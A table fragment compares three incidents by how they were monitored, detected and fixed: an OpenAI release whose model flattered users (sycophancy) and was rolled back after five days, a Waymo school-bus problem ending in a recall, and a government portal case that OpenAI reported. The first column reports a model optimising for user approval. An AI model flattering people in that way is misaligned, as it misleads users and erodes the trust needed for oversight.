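| Did a monitor measure it? | No release test did; user ratings measured approval | Yes, Waymo's field monitoring and the district's bus cameras | No alarm seems to have led to action; OpenAI searched its records later |
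| Who noticed? | Users and OpenAI staff | Waymo, the school district and the media | OpenAI |
| How long did detection take? | About 3 days | 9 to 38 days to find the cause | Up to 54 days |
| How long did the response take, counted from the start? | 5 days to restore the old version | 56 days to update every car | Just under 83 days to tell the government; 88 to close the portal |
| What changed? | Sycophancy tests; behaviour problems can block a launch | A software fix and a recall; NHTSA is examining whether the fix was adequate | The agency closed the portal and began repairs; the government ordered a review |
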